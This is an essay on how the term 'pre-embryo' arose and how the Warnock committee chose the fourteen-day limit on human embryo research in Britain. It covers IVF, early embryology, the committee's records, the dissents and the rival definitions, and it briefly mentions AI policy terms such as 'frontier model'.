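# The "pre-embryo" and the fourteen-day rule: how a coined category helped settle a moral dispute, and whether AI policy terms do the same

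## Embryo research in Britain before the word "pre-embryo"

"Pre-embryo" is a name for what develops from a fertilised human egg until about day fourteen. British scientists brought the term into public use in the mid-1980s, when Parliament was considering whether to ban experiments on human embryos. In 1990 Parliament allowed such experiments, under licence, up to the fourteenth day.

The episode raises the broader question of whether a new name can settle what is permissible. Renaming an embryo does not change it, but it may change which rules people apply to it and how they feel about it. The question has since come up in AI policy, where terms such as "frontier model", meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, help decide which systems a law covers.

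In a 1994 article, *The Triumph of the Pre-Embryo*, the sociologist Michael Mulkay argued that the spread of the word in Britain helped to resolve the moral problem of embryo research, because it convinced people that this was not research on human beings, or because it let people who were already convinced say so. That sentence does not specify which, and changing people's minds is very different from giving them a way to say what they already think. First Things' *Politicizing Science*, a commentary by an opponent of embryo research, quotes Mulkay's sentence and treats the word as plain propaganda. Mulkay was more cautious, and in his book *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997) he attributed the research lobby's success to "a combination of many different factors".

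### In vitro fertilisation and its spare embryos

Research on human embryos in Britain grew out of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilisation of an egg outside the body. Doctors first offered IVF to women who produced healthy eggs but whose fallopian tubes were damaged, so the egg could not travel from the ovary to the womb. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually known as the Warnock report, describes the procedure. A doctor removes a ripe egg shortly before the ovary would have released it, usually with a laparoscope, an optical instrument for operating inside the abdomen. The egg goes into a dish with the partner's semen. Once the fertilised egg has begun to divide, the doctor transfers it to the womb.

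Robert Edwards, the Cambridge scientist behind the technique, came to it from genetics. Johnson recounts in *Robert Edwards* (2011) that Edwards wanted to know whether conditions such as Down syndrome began with errors in the ripening egg, and that testing embryos for inherited disease was his main goal until 1968. That year he met Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist skilled in laparoscopy with a long-standing interest in infertility. They reported the early stages of human fertilisation in the laboratory in 1969 and, according to *Species Choice and Model Use*, more advanced embryos in 1971.

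In February 1971, Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe applied for a grant from the Medical Research Council, the main public funder of British medical science. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) describes how they proposed to relieve infertility and offered a possible way to avoid the birth of children with certain inherited disorders. The Council rejected the application. Scientists cited both benefits again in the 1980s, when they had to defend embryo research in public.

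Louise Brown, the first baby to come from an egg fertilised outside the body, was born in Oldham, Lancashire, in July 1978 through the work of Edwards, Steptoe and their colleague Jean Purdy. Others quickly copied them, and by 1984 there were more than a hundred IVF clinics around the world, according to the *Introduction* to Mulkay's 1997 book.

The technique leaves embryos over because it often fails. The Department of Health & Social Security report includes 1983 figures from Bourn Hall, the clinic that Steptoe and Edwards ran. Doctors there carried out 967 operations to collect eggs that year. They obtained at least one egg in 934 of them and at least one embryo in 762, and they transferred one or more embryos to the woman in all 762 cases. About one in four of these transfers led to a pregnancy, 192 in total, including pregnancies that later miscarried. Most of the failures came after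 the embryo had left the laboratory.

Doctors responded by giving the woman drugs that ripen several eggs in one cycle, a method called superovulation, and fertilising every egg they could collect. With normal semen, at least three quarters of the eggs usually fertilised. Transferring more than one embryo improved the chance of pregnancy, but transferring too many risked triplets or more, which made miscarriage and premature birth more likely. A good cycle could therefore produce more embryos than anyone wanted to transfer. The clinic could freeze the rest for later, give them to another couple, use them in research or let them die.

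IVF also needed research. By 1984 the committee thought the technique was an established treatment, but a majority of its members held that infertility treatment could not have advanced without embryo research and would not advance further if that research stopped. Animals were no substitute for some purposes, and supporters of research gave the examples of studying Down's syndrome, the process of human fertilisation and the effects of drugs on human tissue. Scientists could use spare embryos or fertilise donated eggs purely for research. Creating embryos for research troubled some people who had no objection to using spare ones.

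### The first fifteen days

The day numbers that follow count from fertilisation and are approximate, since embryos vary and embryologists date some of the stages slightly differently.

**Fertilised egg to morula (days 0 to 4).** Egg and sperm join to form a single cell, the zygote, with chromosomes from both parents. It divides without growing much. *The Periconceptional Environment and Cardiovascular Disease* reports two cells at 24 hours, four at 40, eight at 50 and sixteen at 72. At around ten cells the embryo tightens into a compact ball called a morula, from the Latin for mulberry.

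Between **days 5 and 7**, fluid collects between the cells and opens a cavity, and the ball becomes a **blastocyst**. *Early human development and stem cell-based human embryo models* (Shahbazi and Pasque, 2024) describes two steps in which the cells specialise. In the first, the outer cells become the trophectoderm, from which the placenta grows, and the cells inside form the inner cell mass. In the second, the inner cell mass separates into the epiblast, which produces all the tissues of the fetus, and the hypoblast, which contributes to the yolk sac. The late blastocyst has about 200 cells. It hatches from the coat that surrounded the egg and is ready to implant.

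In humans, cell fates are not yet fixed at the blastocyst stage. Shahbazi and Pasque report that trophectoderm cells can still form inner cells, and that isolated inner cells can form trophectoderm under the right chemical treatment. Mouse cells have lost this ability by the same stage.

**Days 7 to 12: implantation and the embryonic disc.** The blastocyst attaches to the lining of the womb and burrows into it. During implantation, some cells of the epiblast form the amnion, the membrane that will enclose the fetus in fluid. The others form a flat sheet, the embryonic disc, from which the fetus develops. Most of the cells present before implantation form the placenta and membranes. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, found the same point in the government's files, in a 1983 briefing paper for the Warnock committee that called the small group of cells that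 becomes the fetus the "embryo proper".

For a long time embryologists knew this second week mostly from dead specimens. Shahbazi and Pasque note that over the last century researchers collected thousands of early embryos from surgically removed wombs.

**The primitive streak appears around day 14 or 15.** It is a line of cells on the disc that shows where the axis from head to tail will run. The Department of Health & Social Security report noted that most authorities put its appearance at about day 15, while *Methodological and Ethical Considerations in the Use of Chordate Embryos* puts it at around day 14. The disc then begins to form three layers, from which the organs will come. The streak is the first visible sign of the axis on the disc, but the tissue around the disc is already lopsided by then. *Stem cell-based embryo models as a tool for reproductive biology* describes a thickening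 at what will be the head end and a connecting stalk at the other, both in place by the end of the second week.

Identical twins form when the embryo from one fertilised egg splits in two. This can happen at several points in the first two weeks, the last of them when the primitive streak forms. Two streaks may then appear on a single embryonic disc and each give rise to a fetus. After that an embryo can no longer become two, and writers on the subject call this point individuation.

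### A gap in the law

British law had almost no rules about an embryo in a dish. The Department of Health & Social Security report reviewed several statutes that protected the embryo or fetus inside a woman's body. The Offences Against the Person Act 1861, read together with the Abortion Act 1967, made abortion a crime except in circumstances Parliament had listed. An Act of 1929 protected a child capable of being born alive. Under an Act of 1976, a child disabled by someone's negligence before birth could, in limited circumstances, recover damages. The 1929 and 1976 Acts did not apply in Scotland. All of these laws presupposed a pregnancy. The human embryo as such had no legal status and no right to life, and no statute governed how long scientists could keep one alive, what they could do with it or whose permission they needed.

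Britain also had no foreign model to copy. Franklin points out that no country had legislated on human fertilisation and embryology when the British government took up the subject.

A well-organised movement already had views on embryo research. Mulkay (1997), in *The background to the debate*, traces it to a reaction against five major liberalising laws on capital punishment, theatre censorship, homosexuality, divorce and abortion. Individual Members of Parliament, acting outside party policy, had brought in these laws in the second half of the 1960s. The reaction lasted well beyond the decade. The movement's leading organisations on abortion, LIFE and the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children (SPUC), campaigned through the 1970s for a return to the traditional family and the moral principles they associated with it. Many Conservative politicians shared their worry about family decline.

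IVF concerned them too. If a human life deserves full protection from fertilisation onwards, then a clinic that discards a spare embryo does the same wrong as a doctor who performs an abortion, and a scientist who experiments on an embryo does something worse. Some who held this view would accept IVF if every embryo was placed in a womb, while others rejected it altogether. According to Franklin, conservative pressure groups also saw the coming regulation of IVF as a chance to overturn the 1967 Abortion Act, so any proposal on embryos could turn into a second fight over abortion.

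Franklin judges that in the autumn of 1982 nobody knew whether most of the public, or most of Parliament, supported IVF or embryo research. Newspapers had celebrated Louise Brown's birth, but there was also a good deal of unease about secret experiments and about science moving faster than people could follow.

### The Warnock committee

The government set up its inquiry in July 1982. A minister told the House of Lords on 31 October 1984 that it had done so because people had come to believe that the issues went beyond medical ethics and that society as a whole should examine them (Hansard). Before the inquiry, doctors and scientists had largely decided such matters among themselves.

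Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, chaired the committee. Her fifteen colleagues included gynaecologists, a general practitioner, a neurologist, a psychiatrist, lawyers, social workers and a professor of theology. Anne McLaren, a biologist who directed the Medical Research Council's unit on mammalian development, knew the most about embryos. The government had deliberately chosen members from different professions and religious traditions, so they were unlikely to agree on the status of the embryo.

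The committee had to consider recent and possible future developments in human fertilisation and embryology, including their social, ethical and legal implications, and to recommend policies and safeguards. Warnock, in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, called these terms of reference "very precise, and in some ways restricted". They were broad enough to cover artificial insemination, egg donation and surrogacy as well as IVF and research. They did not cover abortion or contraception, which gave the committee a formal reason to stay out of the abortion dispute, although it still had to refer to abortion law.

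The committee decided early on what it would mean by "embryo". It noted that definitions varied and chose to start from the meeting of egg and sperm. It defined the embryonic stage as the six weeks after fertilisation. The report that reached Parliament in 1984 therefore used the same word for a fertilised egg in a dish on day one and for what was in the womb on day forty.

### Timeline, 1978 to 1990

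The political dates after 1984 come mainly from Theodosiou and Johnson and from the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the campaign for embryo research and tells the story from the campaigners' point of view.

- **July 1978:** birth of Louise Brown.
- **October 1980:** Bourn Hall clinic opens.
- **July 1982:** the government appoints the Warnock committee.
- **18 July 1984:** the government publishes the committee's report, which recommends allowing research under licence up to fourteen days after fertilisation. Parliament reacts with hostility.
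- **1985:** Enoch Powell, a veteran right-wing MP, introduces a Bill to ban embryo research and comes close to success. Supporters of research found a campaign called Progress. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority (VLA) to license research while there is no law.
- **Mid-1980s:** "pre-embryo" enters public use.
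- **Late 1986:** scientists hold two meetings, in November and December, on testing embryos for inherited disease, and work on such tests speeds up.
- **1990:** a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announces the first pregnancies after embryo testing, five days before the House of Commons votes on research. Parliament passes the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, with the fourteen-day rule in it.

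## How the Warnock committee chose fourteen days

The first official proposal for a fourteen-day limit came from the United States. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* reported that the federal government had made no new grants for IVF research since August 1975. An Ethics Advisory Board at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) had to review any application, and one from Vanderbilt University was waiting. The board used the occasion to consider the ethics of the whole field. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the board held eleven hearings in nine cities and went through more than two thousand documents from the public.

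In May 1979 the board concluded that the human embryo deserved "profound respect", though not necessarily all the rights of a person. It noted that many embryos die in natural reproduction, and it accepted some further loss to help infertile couples. Research on embryos that would not be transferred to a woman had to aim mainly at making embryo transfer safe and effective. The people who gave the eggs and sperm had to consent to their use in this research. No one could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond the usual time for "the completion of implantation", which the board put at fourteen days after fertilisation.

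The board defined "acceptable from an ethical standpoint" as "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted". Its conclusions give no reason why the end of implantation should matter morally, and the fourteen-day condition mentions neither the primitive streak nor twinning. Loseva and Gladyshev (2024), in *The beginning of becoming a human*, describe day fourteen as an arbitrary point chosen by a divided board, after the embryo has implanted but before it has formed differentiated tissues. The American report had little practical effect, but it published the fourteen-day limit four years before the British committee settled on it, and without most of the reasons the British would give.

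### The letters and the candidate days

Franklin reconstructed the British decision from files found in a government repository in Burnley, Lancashire, in January 2016. The Warnock committee met eighteen times between October 1982 and June 1984. It discussed experiments on embryos throughout its twelfth meeting, on 9 November 1983, which fifteen of the sixteen members attended.

The first item for discussion was a one-page count of letters. Eight correspondents supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. The count left little doubt that research would need visible limits, even though people who write to an inquiry are not a representative sample of the public and an organised movement was already campaigning on the subject.

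The committee received 695 letters and submissions from the public, and evidence from nearly 300 organisations and people working in the field. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, could not establish how members weighed all this. Nobody published the evidence, and the House of Commons Library has since mislaid most of its copies.

Jenny Croft, one of the committee's two secretaries, recorded in October 1983 that Warnock, the chair, had told officials in confidence that she could find no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage. Croft thought Warnock still recognised that public feeling called for controls, and probably for a cut-off point. Warnock therefore accepted the need for a limit before she had a reason to choose any particular day.

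The secretariat set out the problem in a briefing document, Paper 57. Members had already agreed to ask what moral status and how much protection an embryo should have, rather than when life begins, which they regarded as a matter of belief as much as science. Paper 57 listed three possible cut-off points. The Home Office and outside bodies suggested others, and the committee summarised the outside bodies' proposals in the Department of Health & Social Security report.

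| Proposed limit | Stage of development | Who proposed or raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 or 6 | Implantation begins | Paper 57; some groups that gave evidence |
| Day 11 to 13 | Implantation ends | Paper 57; Medical Research Council; Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | Primitive streak about to appear or just forming | Paper 57; British Medical Association |
| Day 17 | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
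| Day 20 | None recorded | Chief Inspector at the Home Office |
| Day 22 or 23, less a few days for safety | Neural tube begins to close | Those who held that only the capacity for pain mattered |

Paper 57 warned members of the "somewhat arbitrary nature" of such points. Supporters of research tended to choose a day according to how long an embryo could survive in the laboratory, so a technical breakthrough could remove the reason for choosing it. These supporters had not offered "a qualitative difference in the embryo before and after the chosen point".

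### From "embryo" to "embryo proper"

At its first meeting the committee had agreed to use "embryo" for everything from fertilisation to the end of the eighth week of gestation, counted from the woman's last period. That is a span of six weeks, the same as in the published report. In the papers for November 1983, the word gradually came to cover much less, a change Franklin follows almost line by line.

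1. Paper 57 began with the agreed definition, under which a fertilised egg is already an embryo.
2. On the same page the officials added a sentence in brackets. "Strictly speaking", they wrote, fertilisation produces a zygote, which becomes a morula and then a blastocyst "before the embryo proper can be identified as a discrete group of cells". They called these first stages "this pre-embryonic period".
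3. Paper 59, on the kinds of research scientists might do, had a two-page annex on development. It started with the broad meaning: each cell of a very early embryo might itself become "a complete embryo".
4. When the annex reached the blastocyst, "embryo" meant only what would grow from the inner cell mass. The remaining cells would contribute nothing "to the embryo, fetus or child".
5. By the end, "embryo" meant only what develops from the embryonic plate, another name for the embryonic disc. Most of the cells in the "pre-implantation embryo" went to make the placenta and membranes, and so had no part in the "embryo proper".

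A diagram of twelve drawings illustrated the same point. The last three all showed the embryonic disc at about day eleven, from different angles and at different sizes.

An experiment on a three-day-old morula is an experiment on an embryo under the first definition, but not under the last, by which the embryo has yet to form. The morula is the same in both cases, but the last definition gave members the qualitative difference that had been missing from Paper 57.

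Franklin believes that someone inserted the bracketed sentence in a hurry. It gives "in vitro development" as the reason the pre-embryonic period matters, which she suspects is a slip for "individual development". But the original wording also makes sense, since an embryo might spend those days in a dish. Either way, officials were writing about a "pre-embryonic period" by October 1983, when they circulated Paper 57.

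The annex drew its dividing line at the embryonic disc, which is present by about day eleven, so it did not lead directly to fourteen days. The committee also did not adopt the narrow definition of "embryo". The Department of Health & Social Security report used "embryo proper" to explain development, but it still called the two-cell stage an embryo and recommended a limit on keeping a "live human embryo", so members could permit research without denying that it was research on embryos.

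### Anne McLaren's missing paper

McLaren probably supplied much of this reasoning, but no copy of the discussion paper that would show it, "Where to Draw the Line?", has been found in any archive. The minutes of the October meeting mention a paper of hers that members already had, and the November agenda lists it, but it never received a number.

Other papers give some idea of what McLaren's paper contained. Croft told Warnock in a briefing note that it already covered most of the substance on defining the limit and that the secretariat could add very little. She also thought it would be wrong for officials to steer the committee on such a central issue. In Paper 60, a two-page summary for members, the secretariat noted that McLaren had described every landmark anyone had suggested as a stopping point.

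Franklin thinks McLaren's paper was very probably the basis for the annex and the committee's whole approach. The evidence is circumstantial. The handwriting on the diagram is not McLaren's, and Jeremy Metters, the other secretary, could not remember in 2016 where the diagram came from. But in 1984 McLaren published an article with the same title as the lost paper, and its argument closely resembles the annex. In it she distinguished an "early embryo" from a "definitive embryo" that starts to develop once the embryonic plate has formed.

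Warnock remembered McLaren's main contribution as a talk at the committee's second meeting, in November 1982, rather than any paper. She praised McLaren's "spellbinding powers of exposition and explanation". Most members had no training in embryology, so they depended heavily on the one colleague who could explain it.

*A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) credits McLaren with proposing the primitive streak as the marker. McLaren thought that if she had to name the stage at which "I began being me", it would be this one. The minutes generally left out members' names, so they don't show who proposed what.

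### The decision of 8 December 1983

The November meeting went much better than the officials had feared, and Croft called it the most constructive so far. The documents Franklin quotes indicate that the committee made the fourteen-day decision later. On 11 November Croft wrote to the Home Office that members had not yet decided on a cut-off point, though she expected one much earlier than the twenty days its Chief Inspector had suggested. Accounts of the committee nevertheless often place the decision at the November meeting, including the British Academy's *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years* and the summary at the head of Franklin's own article.

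At the November meeting, members had agreed to consider the question by type of embryo, then by age, then by category of research. They had also reached a view on whether to allow research on each type of embryo, except those that scientists might create specially for research.

The committee chose the number at its next meeting, on 8 December. According to the minutes, some members suggested fourteen days because they felt scientists widely regarded it as reasonable. By then an embryo in the womb would have finished implanting, and the primitive streak would have just begun to form. The committee agreed on the wording "Not beyond the completion of the implantation stage or 14 days post fertilisation", and also referred to the streak. This wording is close to the American condition of 1979, although Franklin does not trace a connection.

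Croft remembered the argument differently when Franklin and Martin Johnson interviewed her in 2008. She thought the question of individuality had persuaded most of the committee. An embryonic disc may produce one primitive streak, two or none, so until the streak stage nobody can tell whether there will be one individual, two or none. The minutes, as Franklin quotes them, list implantation, the streak and scientific opinion as the reasons and do not mention twins. Croft was looking back some twenty-five years and admitted that her memory was vague. Still, the argument was certainly available to members, since the published report mentions twinning in its account of the streak.

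### A biological reason and a calendar

In a 2008 interview with the same two researchers, Warnock distinguished the reason for the limit from the form it had to take. She said McLaren had given the committee "a kind of rationale" by explaining how the embryo develops. The streak appears, differentiation follows, and twins remain possible until about day fifteen. This explanation let members justify choosing one day over another, but Warnock insisted that they had never claimed the embryo was completely different afterwards.

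But a limit set at a stage of development would have made bad criminal law. Another scientist might argue that a different stage was more important, or a researcher with an embryo past the limit might plead that it was developing late. "It was no good having a developmental point", Warnock said. The committee needed a limit in days, which anyone could count on a calendar, so that the embryo had to be destroyed on a certain date. Loseva and Gladyshev quote her later remark that thirteen or fifteen days would have done as well, and that she preferred fourteen "simply because everyone can count up to 14".

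The biology makes it reasonable to stop research around the end of the second week, but it doesn't justify day fourteen in particular, since embryos vary and most authorities say the primitive streak appears at about day fifteen. Counting days makes the limit precise, but a limit of seven or twenty-one days would be just as precise.

Croft was less comfortable with the result. "There isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special", she said in 2008, so justifying fourteen days was "a bit tortuous". The committee could not choose the longest time an embryo would survive in the laboratory, because "some clever person" might then keep one going for twenty-one days and leave the rule without a defence. It needed a reason that would still hold as the technology improved, but she doubted that the one it found was "a justifiable position intellectually" in the long run.

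The committee had admitted something similar in its Department of Health & Social Security report, where it wrote that development is continuous and that biology offered no single stage beyond which nobody should keep an embryo alive. It still thought a precise decision was necessary "in order to allay public anxiety". It then argued briefly that the objection to research is that each embryo is a potential human being, and that because the primitive streak marks the start of the embryo's individual development at about day fifteen, an earlier day is a desirable place to stop. Loseva and Gladyshev describe a different calculation, in which the committee took the first signs of the nervous system at day seventeen and subtracted a few days for safety. In the report, the committee attributed the idea of subtracting days to people who thought the limit should depend on when an embryo could feel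 pain, and did not adopt it.

Critics on both sides called the line arbitrary. Cavaliere recounts that they agreed there was no morally significant difference between embryos of thirteen, fourteen and fifteen days. Some supporters of research therefore wanted it to continue for as long as scientists could keep an embryo alive, while opponents wanted no research at all. Cavaliere replies that complaints about philosophical consistency are misplaced, because the committee's job was to find a workable compromise between people who would never agree on the status of the embryo.

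Franklin also defends the line, arguing that a law must be open to change if it is to last. But she finds something disingenuous in resting it on "biological fact" when the agreement was social. Members wanted research to continue, thought it could do so only with a limit, and needed a limit that people could understand and courts could enforce. The embryology made that compromise easier to accept, but it could not show that the compromise was right.

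### The recommendation and the dissents

The published recommendation put the limit in days alone. Nobody could keep an IVF embryo alive, or use it in research, beyond fourteen days after fertilisation unless it had been transferred to a woman's womb. Time in a freezer did not count. Researchers would need a licence, and it would be a crime to break the limit or to use an embryo in the laboratory without authorisation. No embryo used in research could be transferred to a woman afterwards. In 1990 Parliament brought the primitive streak back into the limit, so the fourteen-day rule now forbids keeping an embryo after fourteen days or after the streak appears, whichever comes first.

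Seven of the sixteen members dissented on research, in two groups.

Madeline Carriline and Jean Walker, both social workers, and John Marshall, a neurologist, opposed all experiments on embryos. Warnock later recalled that they held the embryo sacred from the start on religious grounds, but their written dissent made a secular argument based on the embryo's potential. They argued that an embryo in the right surroundings will develop into something everyone accepts as a person, while an egg or a sperm alone will not, and that it is wrong to create something with that potential and then deliberately destroy it. This argument did not depend on when a person begins. They wrote, much as the majority thought, that people have to decide that question on moral principles and cannot settle it as a matter of fact. They accepted that clinics could freeze spare embryos or let them die, but held that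 no one should experiment on them.

The three used the example of heart transplants to answer the claim that infertility treatment needed such research. Surgeons had improved the operation by trying to save each patient, with help from animal experiments. They had never operated on a patient they intended to let die in order to learn something. The three also predicted that doctors would collect more eggs than a treatment required in order to have embryos left over, and that the word "spare" "would become a euphemism".

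The second group accepted research on spare embryos up to fourteen days but objected to making embryos for research. Its members were Scott Baker, a lawyer; A. O. Dyson, a theologian; N. L. Edwards, the chair of a health authority; and Wendy Greengross, a general practitioner. The whole committee had agreed that the human embryo should have a special status, and these four could not reconcile that with creating an embryo and allowing it no chance of implantation. They appealed to the doctrine of double effect, under which an act that would be wrong if chosen for its own sake may be permissible as a by-product of a well-meant one. Spare embryos are a by-product when a clinic fertilises eggs to treat a couple, whereas a laboratory that fertilises eggs for an experiment intends from the beginning to destroy the embryos.

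The remaining nine replied that an embryo has the same moral status wherever it came from, and that neither kind would be placed in a womb. They also argued, on practical grounds, that scientists could not study fertilisation without sometimes producing an embryo. Better freezing would leave fewer spare embryos, because couples would keep them for later attempts. Spare embryos also made poor research material, because doctors transferred the healthiest embryos to the woman.

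Neither group of dissenters proposed a different day. The three thought any experiment was wrong, whatever the embryo's age, so no fact about the primitive streak could have changed their minds. The four accepted the limit but disagreed with the majority about where the embryos could come from. Thirteen members could therefore accept research on spare embryos up to day fourteen, despite disagreeing about much else.

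### What the limit cost researchers

Matthews, Franklin and colleagues write that the fourteen-day limit placed no tangible restriction on research, since nobody could then grow a human embryo past five or six days, and that supporters of research therefore lost little by agreeing to it. Opponents, however, gave up the complete ban they wanted.

The records suggest a slightly longer period. Cavaliere puts the practical limit before 2016 at about seven days, and the Progress Educational Trust at no more than nine, for embryos growing alongside cells from the lining of the womb. Edwards (2001), in *The bumpy road to human in vitro fertilization*, shows a hatched blastocyst from early IVF work at day nine, with a large embryonic disc. While the committee was sitting, *Human Chorionic Gonadotropin Secreted by Preimplantation Embryos Cultured in vitro* (1984) reported two embryos cultured for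 more than seven days.

Before the fourteen-day limit became law, *Chorionic gonadotropin secretion by human embryos in vitro* (1988) reported keeping 38 embryos in culture for fourteen days. The embryos came from an IVF programme and were unfit for transfer or freezing. Levels of a hormone that the embryo secretes in early pregnancy rose fiftyfold after a blastocyst attached to the surface of the dish. It is therefore too strong to say that nobody could reach day fourteen. But keeping embryonic tissue alive that long is easier than growing an embryo that develops much as it would in the womb, and laboratories came close to that only in 2016.

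The charge is largely correct for 1984, because the limit gave embryologists several days more than they could normally use. Some groups had asked the committee to stop research at the beginning of implantation, around day six, which would have ruled out work that laboratories were already doing. Researchers did accept other burdens, including licences and the threat of prosecution, in a field that the law had previously left almost entirely unregulated.

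The committee was making rules for techniques that did not exist yet. The secretariat had warned that technology could overtake a practical cut-off, and Croft explained that members avoided one for this reason. They also considered ectogenesis, the growing of a child entirely outside the womb. They thought it lay beyond any future they could predict, and answered public fears about it by pointing out that growing an embryo past fourteen days would be a crime. A ban of this kind doesn't stop scientists from doing anything they can already do, which helps to explain why they accepted it. It starts to restrict them once they learn how to grow embryos past the limit. The three members who opposed all research doubted that the ban would survive that long. In their dissent, published alongside the recommendation, they noted that people were already asking for research beyond the fourteenth day.

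## How "pre-embryo" was coined and spread

The American biologist Clifford Grobstein used the word "pre-embryo" in *Scientific American* in June 1979, then stopped using it for years. The word entered British public life in 1985, in guidelines from the Voluntary Licensing Authority (VLA).

Ferrer Colomer and Pastor (2012), in *The preembryo's short lifetime*, give a detailed history of the word "pre-embryo". They document the dates well, but they believe the word's purpose was to weaken respect for the embryo, so their account of people's motives needs some caution. They found no scientific article before Grobstein's that used the word. At least one author had used it in print in 1960 without explaining it, so Grobstein was probably the first to build an argument on it.

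Grobstein's own meaning is less clear. Piciocchi and Martinelli (2016), in *The change of definitions in a multidisciplinary landscape*, connect the 1979 word with twinning, and so with a boundary at fourteen days. The anatomist Kischer (1997), in *The Big Lie in Human Embryology*, agrees that Grobstein discussed twins, but thinks the article's real test was whether other people would recognise the embryo as human by its appearance. On that reading, the original "pre-embryo" stage would have lasted about nine weeks, more than four times as long as the later fourteen-day one. Kischer's interpretation may not be reliable, because he is a hostile reader and wrongly states that the Warnock committee supported the word.

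The article had little influence. Grobstein wrote about early embryos again in 1982 and 1985 without using the word, and left it out of a 1985 letter to *Nature* defending research.

### The founding of the VLA

The VLA grew out of alarm at Parliament's reaction to the Warnock report. Most of the peers who spoke in the House of Lords on 31 October 1984 opposed embryo research. Theodosiou and Johnson quote a memo that Joan Box, an official at the Medical Research Council, wrote shortly afterwards. The Council's advisers had drafted a response suggesting that the Council join the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists in setting up a temporary, voluntary licensing scheme. The strength of feeling in the Lords worried the College's president, Callum Macnaughton, who wanted the two bodies to act together. Box had also heard that Norman Fowler, the minister responsible for health, was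 under pressure to suspend research and might ask them to regulate themselves.

Enoch Powell introduced his Bill to ban embryo research on 5 December 1984, and the House of Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66 on 15 February 1985. Accounts differ on when the VLA started work. Peter Braude, a doctor who had campaigned against the Bill, told a 2023 conference that the VLA first met three days before Powell introduced it, according to Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* Ferrer Colomer and Pastor say that the Council announced the new body in March 1985. Either way, Box's memo shows that the plan for a licensing body came before the Bill.

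The Bill ran out of time after its opponents made long speeches to prevent a final vote. The VLA went on inspecting clinics and issuing licences, and in December 1988 it became the Interim Licensing Authority.

### The 1985 guidelines

In its response to the Warnock report, the Medical Research Council still used "embryo" in the broad sense. It asked the government to confirm that the word meant "a viable conceptus developed from a fertilised egg".

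In April 1985 the physiologist Sir Andrew Huxley, then president of the Royal Society, argued in *New Scientist* for a narrower meaning of "embryo". He distinguished the "embryo" from the "embryo proper" and the "definitive embryo". Officials had already used "embryo proper" and "pre-embryonic period" in the Warnock committee's papers in 1983, and Anne McLaren had used "definitive embryo" in 1984, so only the public campaign for a narrower meaning was new in 1985. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor, however, call these distinctions new and ask why they appeared just after the vote on Powell's Bill.

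The VLA used the word "pre-embryo", though Huxley did not. Its guidelines, which the *Times Higher Education Supplement* and *The Lancet* reported in mid-June, applied it to "the collection of dividing cells up to the determination of the primitive streak". The VLA explained that "embryo" had traditionally meant the stage when organs begin to form.

This definition ended the pre-embryo stage at almost the same point as the Warnock committee's limit on research, so in the VLA's terms, a scientist who kept to the limit never experimented on an embryo.

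Later writers often credit McLaren with inventing the word. She sat on the VLA, and Ferrer Colomer and Pastor consider her the word's most active promoter. Their account of how the VLA came to use it at one of its first meetings traces back to a private conversation between McLaren and the writer Patricia Spallone in February 1987. McLaren is therefore an important witness, but the account does not establish that she proposed the word, or that whoever did had read Grobstein.

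### The American Fertility Society

In September 1986 the ethics committee of the American Fertility Society, a professional body for infertility specialists, published a report that also used "preembryo". Six of the committee's eleven members belonged to the Society. The committee included Grobstein, as its embryologist, and Richard McCormick, a Catholic theologian who had served on the Ethics Advisory Board of 1979.

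Howard Jones, an IVF doctor on the committee, later described the choice as a lucky coincidence, since the VLA had been "selecting a name" for the same stage in June 1985 and had chosen the same one. He may be right, but the evidence is mostly his recollection. The VLA's guidelines had been in print for more than a year when the American report came out, and the committee knew the Warnock report well. But the committee did not need to borrow the word from Britain, because one of its members, Grobstein, had used it in 1979. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor point out that the report's long bibliography lists none of Grobstein's articles, so this explanation is also unproven.

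### Where each definition ends

*The Case of the Preembryo*, a hostile article from the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, quotes the American definition of a preembryo as the "product of gametic union from fertilization to the appearance of the embryonic axis". The committee added that the stage lasts until fourteen days after fertilisation and that the definition implied no moral evaluation.

McLaren gave a slightly different definition in 1986. She used "pre-embryo", or "conceptus", for everything that develops from the fertilised egg, until the end of implantation. She used "embryo" for the small part of it that later becomes the fetus and that embryologists can first distinguish at the primitive streak stage. Taken literally, her definition leaves a day or more between the end of the pre-embryo and the beginning of the embryo.

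Others ended the stage much earlier or later. *Nature* said in 1987 that the VLA used the word for a fertilised egg that had not yet implanted, which would end the stage about a week too soon. The embryologists Ronan O'Rahilly and Fabiola Müller, whom Kischer quotes, complained that the *Nomina Embryologica*, the profession's official list of terms, extended the stage to include the formation of the neural tube, which develops into the brain and spinal cord.

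| Definition | What ends the stage | Approximate day |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature*'s description of the VLA's usage, 1987 | Start of implantation | 6 or 7 |
| McLaren, 1986 | End of implantation | 11 to 13 |
| American Fertility Society, 1986 | Appearance of the embryonic axis | 14 |
| VLA, 1985 | Determination of the primitive streak | 14 or 15 |
| *Nomina Embryologica*, 1989 | Completion of the neural tube | 28 |

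The differences between the VLA's, McLaren's and the American committee's definitions hardly mattered in practice, since few laboratory embryos lived that long. But they show that people agreed on the word before they agreed on which event ended the stage. The definitions mainly shared a length of about two weeks, which was also the limit on research.

### Progress and the spread of the word

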